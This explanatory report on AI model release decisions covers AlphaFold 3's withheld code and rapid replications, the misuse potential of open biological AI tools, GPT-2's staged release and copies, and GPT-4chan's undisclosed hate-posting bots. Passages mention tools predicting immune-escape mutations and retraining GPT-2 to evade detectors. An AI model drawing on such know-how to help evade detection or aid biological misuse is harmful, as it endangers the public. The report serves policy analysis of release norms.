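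*AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to *Nature* by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, objected that nobody outside the company could check the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims. One of them had reviewed the paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The website did not accept new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the main claims. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms, but the signatories expected that turning it into working software would take months. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

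DeepMind wanted the credit that comes with a *Nature* paper, but it also had a business to protect, since its spin-off Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. DeepMind said at first that offering the model through a website struck the right balance between access for researchers and its commercial interests, according to the *Nature* news report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected that DeepMind had taken the standing of a scientific publication while disclosing no more than a company would in a post on its own website.

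*Nature*'s policy favours sharing code but allows exceptions. Its editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal weighs many factors in such decisions, including biosecurity (preventing harm from dangerous organisms and toxins). The journal also had its own reason to be flexible, because a strict rule might have sent an important paper elsewhere. One of Retraction Watch's readers argued that it is better for companies to publish major advances with restrictions than to keep them secret.

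Biosecurity was probably not DeepMind's own reason for limiting access. The company's launch announcement mentioned consultations with more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry, but an opinion piece in the magazine Undark pointed out that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as a reason. Within a week of publication, when the letter had more than 500 signatures, the developers promised to release the model and its weights for academic use within six months, which also suggests that danger was not the main concern.

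AlphaFold 3's developers released its source code on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but scientists had to apply for the weights, and approval took two or three days (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*).

By then, the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance and the American start-up Chai Discovery had released their own systems modelled on DeepMind's published description. Chai's came out in September, four months after the paper. Within days of DeepMind's release, researchers at MIT published Boltz-1, which they reported to be about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 and which companies could use freely. The replications gave drug developers access that DeepMind had refused them. If AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, DeepMind's restriction would have given little protection, because several teams could rebuild the model from the paper and,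 as with the unilateralist's curse, only one of them had to release it to make the capability public.

### Open tools, few safeguards

AlphaFold 3 is one of many biological AI tools. Others design proteins, plan changes to genomes or predict how a mutation will affect a virus. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy research organisations, rated 57 of the most advanced tools for possible misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as causing high concern and 15 more as needing a closer look case by case. Several of the 13 can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus escape people's immunity.

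*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the 13 high-concern tools, or at least eight, were open source. The assessors also considered how easily people could obtain each tool, so openness may partly explain why some of these tools rated so badly.

A broader survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, found that of 1,196 models released since September 2024, 58 percent came with open code for running them and 23 percent with open weights. Developers had documented a risk assessment before release for 2.5 percent of the models, and safeguards of any kind for 3.2 percent. Large general-purpose language models raised even these figures considerably, since 95 percent of them had safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent of the specialised biological models.

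Many of these models probably need no safeguards, so the low share does not by itself prove neglect. The share of high-concern tools with effective safeguards would be more useful, but neither survey gives it. Epoch AI did not test whether the safeguards it counted worked.

Effective safeguards are hard to build into a model that anyone can download. The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 left certain viruses and other pathogens out of the training data. But someone with the weights can train the model further on the missing data, and retraining is routine in this field. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey are retrained versions of earlier ones. It is also unclear how much leaving data out achieves, because, as *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out, a model might pick up the same abilities from distantly related organisms.

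Universities build most of these tools, and their researchers' careers depend on getting credit for their work. The AlphaFold 3 letter shows how strongly many of them expect code to be open. Most of the models are also small and cheap to train compared with commercial AI models, so a developer that holds one back for safety can expect others to replicate it.

NTI, a security non-profit, proposes managed access, in which developers sort tools by risk and vet users before sharing the riskier ones. DeepMind's application form for the AlphaFold 3 weights is a simple version of this. The form doesn't help much if a similar model is available without one, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* makes the same point about safeguards on general AI models.

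### How much would an attacker gain?

Experts disagree about how much AI adds to the danger of a biological attack, partly because they have different kinds of help in mind. A chatbot might let less skilled people attempt what only specialists could do before. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some specialised tools might instead let people who are already skilled carry out worse attacks.

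RAND's early test of chatbots found no measurable added risk, but Brent and McKelvey argued in a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that newer models do add risk.

There is less evidence about specialised tools. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, and the team were experts with a good laboratory. A RAND project that brought together about 25 specialists in 2025 reported that scientists and policymakers do not fully understand how much harm the most capable AI models could enable.

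The main question is whether it is harder to design a pathogen or to make one. A computer design harms nobody until someone produces and tests it, which takes equipment, materials and trained people. If a lack of these stops most attackers, publishing another design tool adds little risk from amateurs. It could still add a lot of risk from a state or a well-equipped group that has a laboratory but lacks a better design.

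Neither obstacle is fixed. Harvard's Belfer Center judges that the physical barriers still matter but are weakening, in part because some companies that make DNA to order do not screen their orders. AI agents may also make the specialised tools easier to use. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), agents built on language models can already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. They may also become able to rebuild some of a restricted tool's functions from published papers and open software, which took expert teams months for AlphaFold 3. Still, a RAND report from August 2026 treats the danger as manageable if governments, scientists and companies build suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

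### From rushed science to rushed safety tests

The AlphaFold 3 dispute was about a developer that shared too little, so it cannot show whether competition makes AI developers test too little. The protein races are more relevant to that question, but only as an analogy.

An AI developer with a trained model faces much the same choice as a biologist with a good crystal. Both can publish now or spend more time on checks while a rival may be about to publish. The experiment with imagined projects is the closest parallel, because scientists who expected a rival planned to skip some of their checks. If the pattern carries over, developers will hurry most over their most capable models, which attract the most competition and most need testing.

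The temptation to rush should in some ways be stronger in AI. Anyone can look up the quality scores of a protein structure, but no comparable score shows how thoroughly a company tested its model. A biologist who rushes also loses part of her own reward because her structure is worse, whereas a developer that skips a safety test may lose nothing if the harm falls on strangers. And although a later team can replace a bad structure, a developer can't recall model weights after publishing them.

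Other differences could make AI companies more cautious than biologists. A scandal can harm a company far more than a low-quality structure harms a biologist, and governments can demand tests. Companies can also see some of what their rivals are doing, whereas the scientists in the model cannot. If AI developers overestimate how much coming second would hurt them, as much as biologists do, better information about that harm might slow them down without any new rule.

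All of this is untested. Nobody has measured, with anything like the precision of the protein studies, what an AI developer gains by releasing first or how much testing it drops when a rival is close. AI also has no obvious counterpart to the structural-genomics groups, which did the same work as other labs but had less interest in being first. A direct test would need the date each model finished training, the safety tests that followed and how long they took, and the dates of rival releases. The release dates are public, but the companies hold most of the other information.

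## GPT-2 (2019): a staged release and its replicators

AI companies rarely explain how they decide when to release a model, but OpenAI did so at length in 2019. It was then a relatively obscure research lab, as its former employee Clark recalled in *Import AI 375* (2024). In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue for several paragraphs in the same style, though it sometimes repeated itself or changed the subject.

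OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. The larger ones wrote more coherently, and OpenAI feared that people would misuse them. So it first published a paper and only the smallest version, then released the other three one at a time over the next nine months.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news stories, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam. People could already do this by hand, but a program could do it far more cheaply. OpenAI was unsure whether holding the model back was right and called the decision an experiment. It expected other researchers to rebuild GPT-2, but hoped that fewer groups would be able to publish such a model at first and that the delay would give people time to discuss the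 consequences.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions; private access to the two largest for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A report and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
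| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

Before releasing each larger version, OpenAI weighed how easily people could use it to produce coherent text, what they had done with the previous version, and how soon others might publish something similar. In May it judged that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and that many groups could already train an equally good model.

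OpenAI lost little credit by waiting. It established priority with its February paper, the press covered the announcement widely, and the announcement included an invitation to apply for jobs. OpenAI mainly delayed the weights, which other people could use. A structural biologist can't as easily take credit for a structure while withholding it, because the archive makes the structure public at about the time the paper appears.

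### What OpenAI learned while it waited

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on its findings, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) divided possible abusers into three groups: amateurs, people with enough programming skill to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. They watched forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but few had explicit plans and none seemed able to carry them out. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that media attention after GPT-2's announcement had prompted it, so OpenAI's public warning may have given some people the idea.

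Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that watching public forums reveals little about state agencies or organised criminals. They knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that amateurs and small-time spammers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had expected.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version. It is fair to judge a release by the risk it adds, but the increase was small partly because OpenAI had already released the 774-million version. The increase from the 355-million version to the largest was more than four times as large. The Cornell researchers also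 found that readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. This showed that GPT-2 could be misused, but not that extremists wanted to use it or would gain much over writing propaganda themselves.

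OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version about 95 percent of the time. At that accuracy, most of the posts it flagged would be false alarms on a website where few posts are machine-written. If 10,000 of a million posts came from GPT-2 and the detector was wrong about 5 percent of each kind, it would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people. About five out of six flagged posts would therefore be human-written. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time. At that level, about nine out of ten flagged posts in this example would be machine-written.

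OpenAI had less success finding out what other laboratories were doing. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. These conversations were awkward because they involved unreleased systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they "were largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". Before the February announcement, OpenAI had not known whether or how soon other labs would publish similar models, which a developer needs to know to adjust for the unilateralist's curse.

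Some groups followed OpenAI's example. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that generates fake news for researchers to study, and initially withheld its larger versions. Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models. Their restraint gave OpenAI's delay more time to work, but that benefit depended on every other capable group also holding back.

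### Connor Leahy's unpublished copy

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) described how he tried to rebuild the largest version of GPT-2, mostly in April and May. The work took him about 200 hours and cost €600 to €800. The cost was low because Google lent him, for free, a cluster of chips that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's.

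On 6 June Leahy announced that he would publish his copy on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He argued, among other things, that contact with such models could help people cope with misinformation. Three OpenAI researchers talked to him for an hour, but he still leaned towards publishing. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, then persuaded him not to publish.

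An argument about precedent changed Leahy's mind. Somebody will eventually build a truly dangerous system, and by then researchers will need to be used to waiting when one of them has a safety concern. A career can depend on publishing a result first, so researchers who delay will lose out unless their colleagues respect the delay, even when the concern turns out to be wrong. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not publish, although he still stood by most of his original case for publishing.

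Leahy's copy turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. His *Addendum* reports its scores on three tests of how well a model predicts text, where a lower score is better. On one of them, OpenAI's model scored 8.6 and his scored 109. He doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had made several mistakes in testing it, and had announced it without checking its strength because he "got cold feet" when he realised what he might have.

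The discovery at first made him more willing to publish, since there was now little to fear. He kept to his decision not to publish mainly as a sign of good faith, and partly because somebody might use his copy to build a better one more quickly.

Some readers suspected that attention from respected researchers had influenced Leahy more than their arguments. The attention may have helped, but his hour with OpenAI, the best-known of the groups involved, had not been enough to change his mind. The episode does show that a student could win recognition by announcing a replication without releasing anything. Leahy later co-founded the research group EleutherAI and the company Conjecture, according to the encyclopedia entry *Connor Leahy*, but it is impossible to tell how much that week in June contributed to his later career.

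He did not give up on open models either. With *GPT-Neo*, EleutherAI set out to build a model the size of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, and give it away.

### The copy that came out

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their copy of the largest version in August, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter one. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* puts the value of the computing, which Google again provided, at about $50,000. They adapted Grover's code and collected their own web pages because OpenAI had not released its training data. Their model scored about as well as the original on most tests.

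They reasoned that if two beginners could rebuild GPT-2, many other people could too, so OpenAI's delay would not stop a determined abuser. They also believed that language models were the best tools for recognising machine-written text, and wanted other researchers to be able to build on theirs. They had tried several times to reach the researchers behind GPT-2 with technical questions, without success, even though OpenAI was struggling to keep track of replications.

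The day after the February announcement, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had already worked out the cost from public information. Training the previous model had taken eight chips a month, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so 80 chips could train it in the same time. Renting the ten servers needed would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) expected a successful replication to take at least a couple of months, and the Brown copy appeared after six.

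Those six months were GPT-2's head start, the time between a capability's first restricted use and its appearance in an open-weight model. From late August, anyone could download a model of the same size and similar quality. OpenAI kept the original private until November, saying it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. After the students released their copy, the delay protected the public only from people who could not make do with it. Most of the groups that replicated GPT-2 did not publish before OpenAI, but, as with the unilateralist's curse, it took only one group to make a comparable model public.

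Publishing brought the students attention, including an article in Analytics India Magazine titled *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, still lists their work as evidence that a skilled abuser could have done the same (*GPT-2 Model Replication*, 2023). But the students depended on free computing from Google, and a malicious group would have had to pay for computing or deceive whoever provided it.

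### The argument over holding back

Many academics thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. They said GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, so the only reason to keep it secret was to make it seem special. Howard agreed that the method was not new, but he thought the critics were overlooking how much GPT-2's writing amazed people outside the field. Showing that something is possible, he argued, is often the most important step in developing a technology. OpenAI could also benefit from the publicity and still be sincerely worried. Howard pointed out that its staff had been studying misuse for some time, and one of them, who had been lead author on a major 2018 report on the subject, was closely involved in the decision.

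Other critics objected that the delay shut out the wrong people. Howard thought the most serious threat was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign. The $100,000 would not stop a government, but it would stop small organisations that might use the model to build defences or to understand what it could do. Even so, he saw value in giving people time to prepare, and he could not decide whether OpenAI should have released the model.

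OpenAI responded by giving four universities and research centres access to the larger versions. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate. Under the standard terms, partners had to show OpenAI their papers 30 days before submitting them, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. The partner's legal liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly limited. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that it would be hard to extend these arrangements to many researchers, and suggested vetting people once for access to several models.

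Defenders could train a detector without GPT-2's weights. OpenAI's best detector was built on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it outperformed one built on a version of GPT-2 of similar size. It learned from samples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had been giving away about 250,000 samples from each version since May. But an abuser could retrain GPT-2 to write differently. When OpenAI retrained it on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one simple detector fell to 76 percent. Outsiders needed the weights to study this kind of evasion in the largest version.

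Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that the danger was exaggerated. He distinguished deceptive technologies, which lose most of their power when people know about them, from destructive ones such as nuclear weapons, which don't. Stalin could rewrite history with doctored photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later made doctoring easy, but society coped because everyone had heard of it.

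Zhang also thought GPT-2 wrote too badly to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showpiece, a story about unicorns, the animals have one distinctive horn in the first sentence and four in the second. He supposed OpenAI had picked unusually good samples, but later learned that he had looked at the wrong page and corrected the article. The unselected samples were much closer to the showpiece than he had thought. The Cornell results also count against this part of his argument, since readers forgave mistakes in a plausible story.

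He also worried that other labs would copy OpenAI's secrecy and that outsiders would no longer be able to check published results. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. A fixed date would have reassured researchers that the delay was temporary, but it would also have made it harder for OpenAI to stop if something went wrong, and being able to stop is the main purpose of a staged release.

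The dispute led to some organised discussion of publication norms, the shared expectations about what researchers should publish and when. OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and research groups, held a meeting on the subject in March and started a joint project in June. Both were voluntary, and neither could have stopped the Brown students from publishing.

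### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Both sides of the debate borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI described its policy as "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics cited the principle that secrecy is a poor defence. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether either idea suits AI.

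Shevlane and Dafoe first consider how much a publication helps attackers. It helps little if attackers could work out the same thing themselves or get it from each other. It also helps little if they cannot understand it or lack the other skills and equipment to use it. Publication therefore helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where attackers can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves.

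Who a release helps depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea may help experts, while code helps weaker programmers and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. OpenAI published the idea behind GPT-2 at once and delayed the weights. The delay was more likely to hold back spammers than governments, and Solaiman and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their own policy.

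How much defenders benefit depends on similar questions and some others. Would they have known about the threat anyway? Will more people work on a solution once they hear about the threat? Does a good solution exist, and what would it take to get everyone to adopt it?

| | A software flaw | A model that writes convincing text |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it without publication? | Often, because flaws are common and fairly easy to find | Some governments could, but most people could not |
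| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Detectors, which attackers can learn to evade |
| How does the defence reach people? | Often by automatic update | Websites must install detectors, and readers must change their habits |

The last two rows show why practices from software may not carry over. A patch removes a flaw completely, and a company can send it to millions of computers overnight. People's tendency to believe what they read can't be fixed this way. In 2019, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up.

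This is also a reply to Zhang's Photoshop example. Warnings make people harder to fool, but they are only a partial defence. Everyone then has to keep putting more effort into deciding what to trust, and some will start to doubt things that are true.

Other fields have this problem too. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system.

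Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse on balance in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not measure this. The only benefit of publication they considered was protection against misuse, so research that increases misuse on balance may still be worth publishing for other reasons.

Their most debatable advice is that researchers should ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This advice conflicts with judging each release by its marginal risk.

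The advice makes sense for a group choosing a rule. Suppose ten labs have similar models and each expects another to publish within a month. Each can truthfully say that publishing would bring the harm forward by only a month, so all ten feel free to publish, even if they would all prefer that nobody did. But the advice works badly for a lab whose rivals have already published. By November 2019, the Brown copy had been public for over two months, and keeping the original private would have protected almost nobody.

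### What happened to the feared harm

When OpenAI released the largest version, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, even though the Brown copy had been available for two or three months. That is too short a time to rule out harm, and covert campaigns may have escaped notice. Still, there was no sign of the sudden surge in machine-written deception that some 2019 coverage had suggested.

Clark later concluded that people can foresee a real danger and still misjudge when it will arrive. He compared the problem to financial trading, where an investor can be right about a price and go broke before it moves (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). GPT-2 fits this description because it showed that computers could write persuasively before they could do so reliably enough to be much use to a propagandist.

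Willison also estimated that training a model of GPT-2's quality cost about $20 in 2024, down from $50,000 in 2019. OpenAI could not have kept the capability scarce for long. At most it could delay the spread, and the value of the delay depended on how people used the time. The detection research and the Cornell and Middlebury studies were valuable, but much of that work could have been done after an immediate release.

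GPT-2 was also an easy test of staged release. The smaller versions gave a good idea of what the larger ones could do, and OpenAI never found anything that would have forced it to stop. If it had, it could have withheld the next version but not recalled the ones people had already downloaded. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights and offered access through an API. This arrangement let it cut off individual users, but it could not prevent other groups from building and publishing their own models. The same problem returned in 2026, when one developer withheld Claude Mythos Preview and another published GLM-5.3.

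The experience made Clark wary of policies designed around a single confident prediction. *GPT2, Five Years On* (Burget, 2024) reproduces a passage in which he recommends a few measures that would be useful however AI develops. One is that governments should systematically track what AI systems can do and how widely they have spread. OpenAI's original announcement had already made this recommendation, but it attracted much less attention than the decision to withhold the weights.

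## GPT-4chan (2022): one person's release and a proposed review board

OpenAI could block abusive uses of GPT-3, but not of GPT-J, a smaller model of the same kind that Connor Leahy's group EleutherAI published for anyone to download and retrain. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, retrained GPT-J on posts from a forum full of hate speech. He let the model post there without telling the forum's users, made a video about it and put the weights online. He had an audience, but he wasn't selling a product or competing with another developer.

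### Thirty thousand posts

4chan is a website where people post anonymously, and its "politically incorrect" board, /pol/, is notorious for racism, misogyny and conspiracy theories. Other researchers had published a dataset of about 134.5 million posts from the board. Kilcher used the dataset to make GPT-4chan, in a project that took about three months, according to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022).

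Mellor (2022) reported in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that Kilcher started with one bot and later added nine more. The bots posted about 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods. In one of those periods they wrote about 15,000 posts, roughly ten a minute, which Kilcher estimated was more than 10 percent of all posts on the board that day.

The bots appeared to be posting from the Seychelles, and users speculated that a government agent or a team was behind them. Some suspected a bot, but others thought the replies were too human. Blank posts eventually gave the bots away. People on /pol/ often post a picture without text, so the model had learned to leave out the text, but it could not add a picture. After Kilcher switched the bots off, users kept accusing each other of being bots.

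Kilcher published his video on 3 June 2022, along with the model's weights, code for running it and a website where anyone could try it. He withheld the code for the bots and asked researchers who wanted records of the bots' conversations to contact him. In his description of the model, *GPT-4chan*, he warned that it would very likely produce hate speech, and advised against using it in the real world without a good understanding of its behaviour and strict limits.

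### Hugging Face's four decisions

Kilcher put the weights on the hosting site Hugging Face a few weeks after telling its staff about the model. According to Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, the company had no content policy that fitted the case and no department for handling such problems. Its decisions are recorded in two public discussions on the model's page, *Decision to Post*, opened by a user called KCramer, and *Conditions for availability*, opened by Kilcher.

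| Order | What Hugging Face did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| First | Left the weights up, but turned off the tool for trying the model in a browser | Researchers could learn from the model, and Kilcher had warned about its problems |
| Second (7 June) | Added a gate that users had to pass before downloading | Ethical concerns about the model |
| Third | Blocked all downloads for the time being | It ran out of time to agree on changes with Kilcher, and racist and sexist content outweighed open research |
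| Fourth | Blocked downloads indefinitely | It could find no licence or gate that would limit the model to research |

Several users had asked Hugging Face to take the weights down while it built the gate, but it left them up. People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before the block. One user had already put a copy on the Internet Archive, and another company later announced in the discussion that it would make more backups of controversial models. Hugging Face did not let Kilcher link to another download from the model's page, but it let him keep a link to his own website, even if that site explained how to get the model.

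A Hugging Face employee later wrote that the staff should have asked Kilcher to delay the release. Such a request was probably the best chance to limit the model's spread, because Kilcher told the company he would accept warnings, registration or even removal from the site. He could still have published the weights elsewhere, but fewer people might have found them.

### What Kilcher said he wanted

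Kilcher described the project as "a prank and light-hearted trolling" in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022). He said he was a YouTuber, not an academic. He gave a more scientific reason for publishing the weights, saying it would let other people reproduce his results.

Kilcher put the most stress on the model's result on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. GPT-4chan did better on it than GPT-3, but it got only 22.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, about the same as random guessing (22.6 percent). The Gradient suggested that the retraining had made the model forget some popular misconceptions, which would bring its answers closer to chance. Kilcher said the result exposed weaknesses in the test. That finding is useful, but he could have given the weights to researchers on request, as he did with the bots' conversations.

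Kilcher also suggested using the model to detect abuse. A program would compare the probabilities that GPT-4chan and the original GPT-J assign to a sentence. If GPT-4chan assigns a much higher probability, the sentence probably resembles what people write on /pol/. Kilcher reported promising first experiments.

Many critics thought Kilcher's real aim was controversy. Kurenkov looked through the public messages on Kilcher's Discord server, a chat forum for his followers, and found evidence of mixed motives. The original plan included a paper on whether 4chan users could tell the bots from people. Those involved had expected some criticism from AI ethics researchers, but had not discussed in writing any harms the project might cause. A few days after the video came out, Kilcher tweeted that these researchers were "just mad I Rick rolled them", a reference to a well-known internet prank.

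Kurenkov concluded that Kilcher had either wanted to provoke people or known that he would. The inference is reasonable, though Kurenkov had criticised Kilcher publicly and could not know what people said in voice chats. The video soon had 143,000 views, making it Kilcher's fifth most watched, but he earned no advertising money from it. His early contact with Hugging Face also suggests that he wanted more than a scandal.

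### What harm did it do?

Kilcher challenged his critics to name a harm that people could cause with the published weights but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. He was asking about marginal risk, and nobody gave him a documented case. Kurenkov replied that it was absurd to publish a tool for spreading hate and call it harmless because nobody had reported any harm within a few days. He also argued that a model already trained to write hate speech saves an abuser work.

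Releasing the model probably saved little work for anyone who knew how to train one. GPT-J and the 4chan posts were free, and Kilcher had followed a published guide to retraining. The release saved more work for programmers who knew little about AI, though they would still have had to write the bots, which Kilcher called "engineering-wise the hard part" in The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022). He also told Vice that it was hard to make the model attack a particular target. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher who writes for the International Committee of the Red Cross, was more worried about volume, since one person had produced 30,000 posts in a few days and a coordinated group could produce far more.

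The bots affected people more directly than the weights did. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Australia, objected that Kilcher had experimented on the forum's users, many of them teenagers, without their consent. Kilcher answered that bots and vile language were normal on /pol/ and that nobody there was "even a bit hurt".

No one measured how the bots' posts affected readers, or even how many of the posts were hateful. Kathryn Cramer, the graduate student who had opened the first discussion on Hugging Face, gave the model four harmless prompts and got offensive or bizarre text from three of them. She guessed that about 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic, but four trials are far too few to support an estimate. Another researcher, Anna Rogers, compared the effect on mental health to passive smoking, where the damage accumulates but nobody can trace it to one source.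 If she was right, the lack of an identifiable victim is weak evidence about the total harm.

The clearest harm in the record was the transphobic and other hateful messages people sent Oakden-Rayner after she criticised the project. Kilcher condemned the messages. He later told The Verge that if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for starting the project, because he could have spent the time on something better for the community.

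### The condemnation

On 21 June 2022, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement called "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July it had 360 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in AI, and Miles Brundage, who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 report. Antonis Papasavva, who was lead author on the paper that introduced the 4chan dataset, also signed.

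Liang and Reich accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on hateful text, such as learning to detect it. But they condemned Kilcher for letting the bots post deceptively on a board they linked to white-supremacist violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo the month before. They did not ask for restrictions on the model's weights.

Public criticism hurts a university researcher, who depends on colleagues for jobs and reviews, more than it hurts someone who wants attention. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that critics had to weigh raising awareness of a problem against giving attention to someone who wanted it. The statement could still influence other researchers considering something similar.

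No existing body could have stopped Kilcher from publishing the weights. He was not doing the work for a university, so no ethics board had to approve it. Hugging Face could refuse to host the file, but he could share it in other ways. 4chan had more power over the bots than anyone had over the weights. Kilcher said the site blocked him, but the bots still posted 30,000 times.

### The review board proposed in May

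Liang and Reich had proposed a review board with Rishi Bommasani and Kathleen Creel on 17 May, less than three weeks before Kilcher's video. They did not want each developer to set its release policy alone, and they thought developers would learn faster by sharing what worked. The board would handle requests from outside researchers in five steps:

1. A developer announces which models it is offering and what research it considers most important.
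2. A researcher sends in a short proposal explaining the aims of the work, the access it needs and how to manage the risks.
3. At least three members of the board, including the developer, review the proposal. They consider its scientific merit, its importance and its ethics, and may negotiate a different kind of access. The board then recommends approving, rejecting or deferring it.
4. The developer makes the final decision.
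5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher access.

Liang and colleagues wanted the board to have members from universities, companies and civil society who understood both the technology and its effects on society. They thought that the public would not trust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without developers might get little done. A developer could reject the board's advice, but others would be able to see that it had. Shared norms would develop gradually from many decisions about particular models and researchers.

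This board would not have stopped Kilcher, because joining would have been voluntary and he would have kept the final say. The proposal also covered only access for researchers, so the bots and the public download were outside its scope. A board like this helps developers who start with a restricted model and want to share it carefully, but, like the principle of conformity, it does not restrain a developer who prefers to act alone.

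The proposed review board might still have helped Hugging Face, which blocked GPT-4chan because it could not find a way to limit the model to research. A board that checked each researcher's plans would have provided a way to do this. Kilcher said many researchers were asking him to run tests on the model. If Hugging Face had sent such requests to a board before the release, some of those researchers could have used the model without the company offering the weights to everyone. But this would have worked only if Kilcher had agreed not to publish the weights elsewhere.

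### What hosting sites require in 2026

Hugging Face announced an updated content policy in June 2023, a year after the dispute. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a central value, both in what people see and in how others depict them. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), an archive of the company's terms, the policy in force in August 2026 restricts content that promotes hate speech and lets the company remove content and suspend accounts, so Hugging Face could now remove GPT-4chan under a written rule. The company may also act against other content as machine learning advances.

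The policy also requires users to take steps, before uploading a model, to reduce the risk that people will use it to make child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this clause as a duty for Australian users. Under the clause, developers are expected to consider how others might misuse a model before they release it, but they assess the risk themselves.

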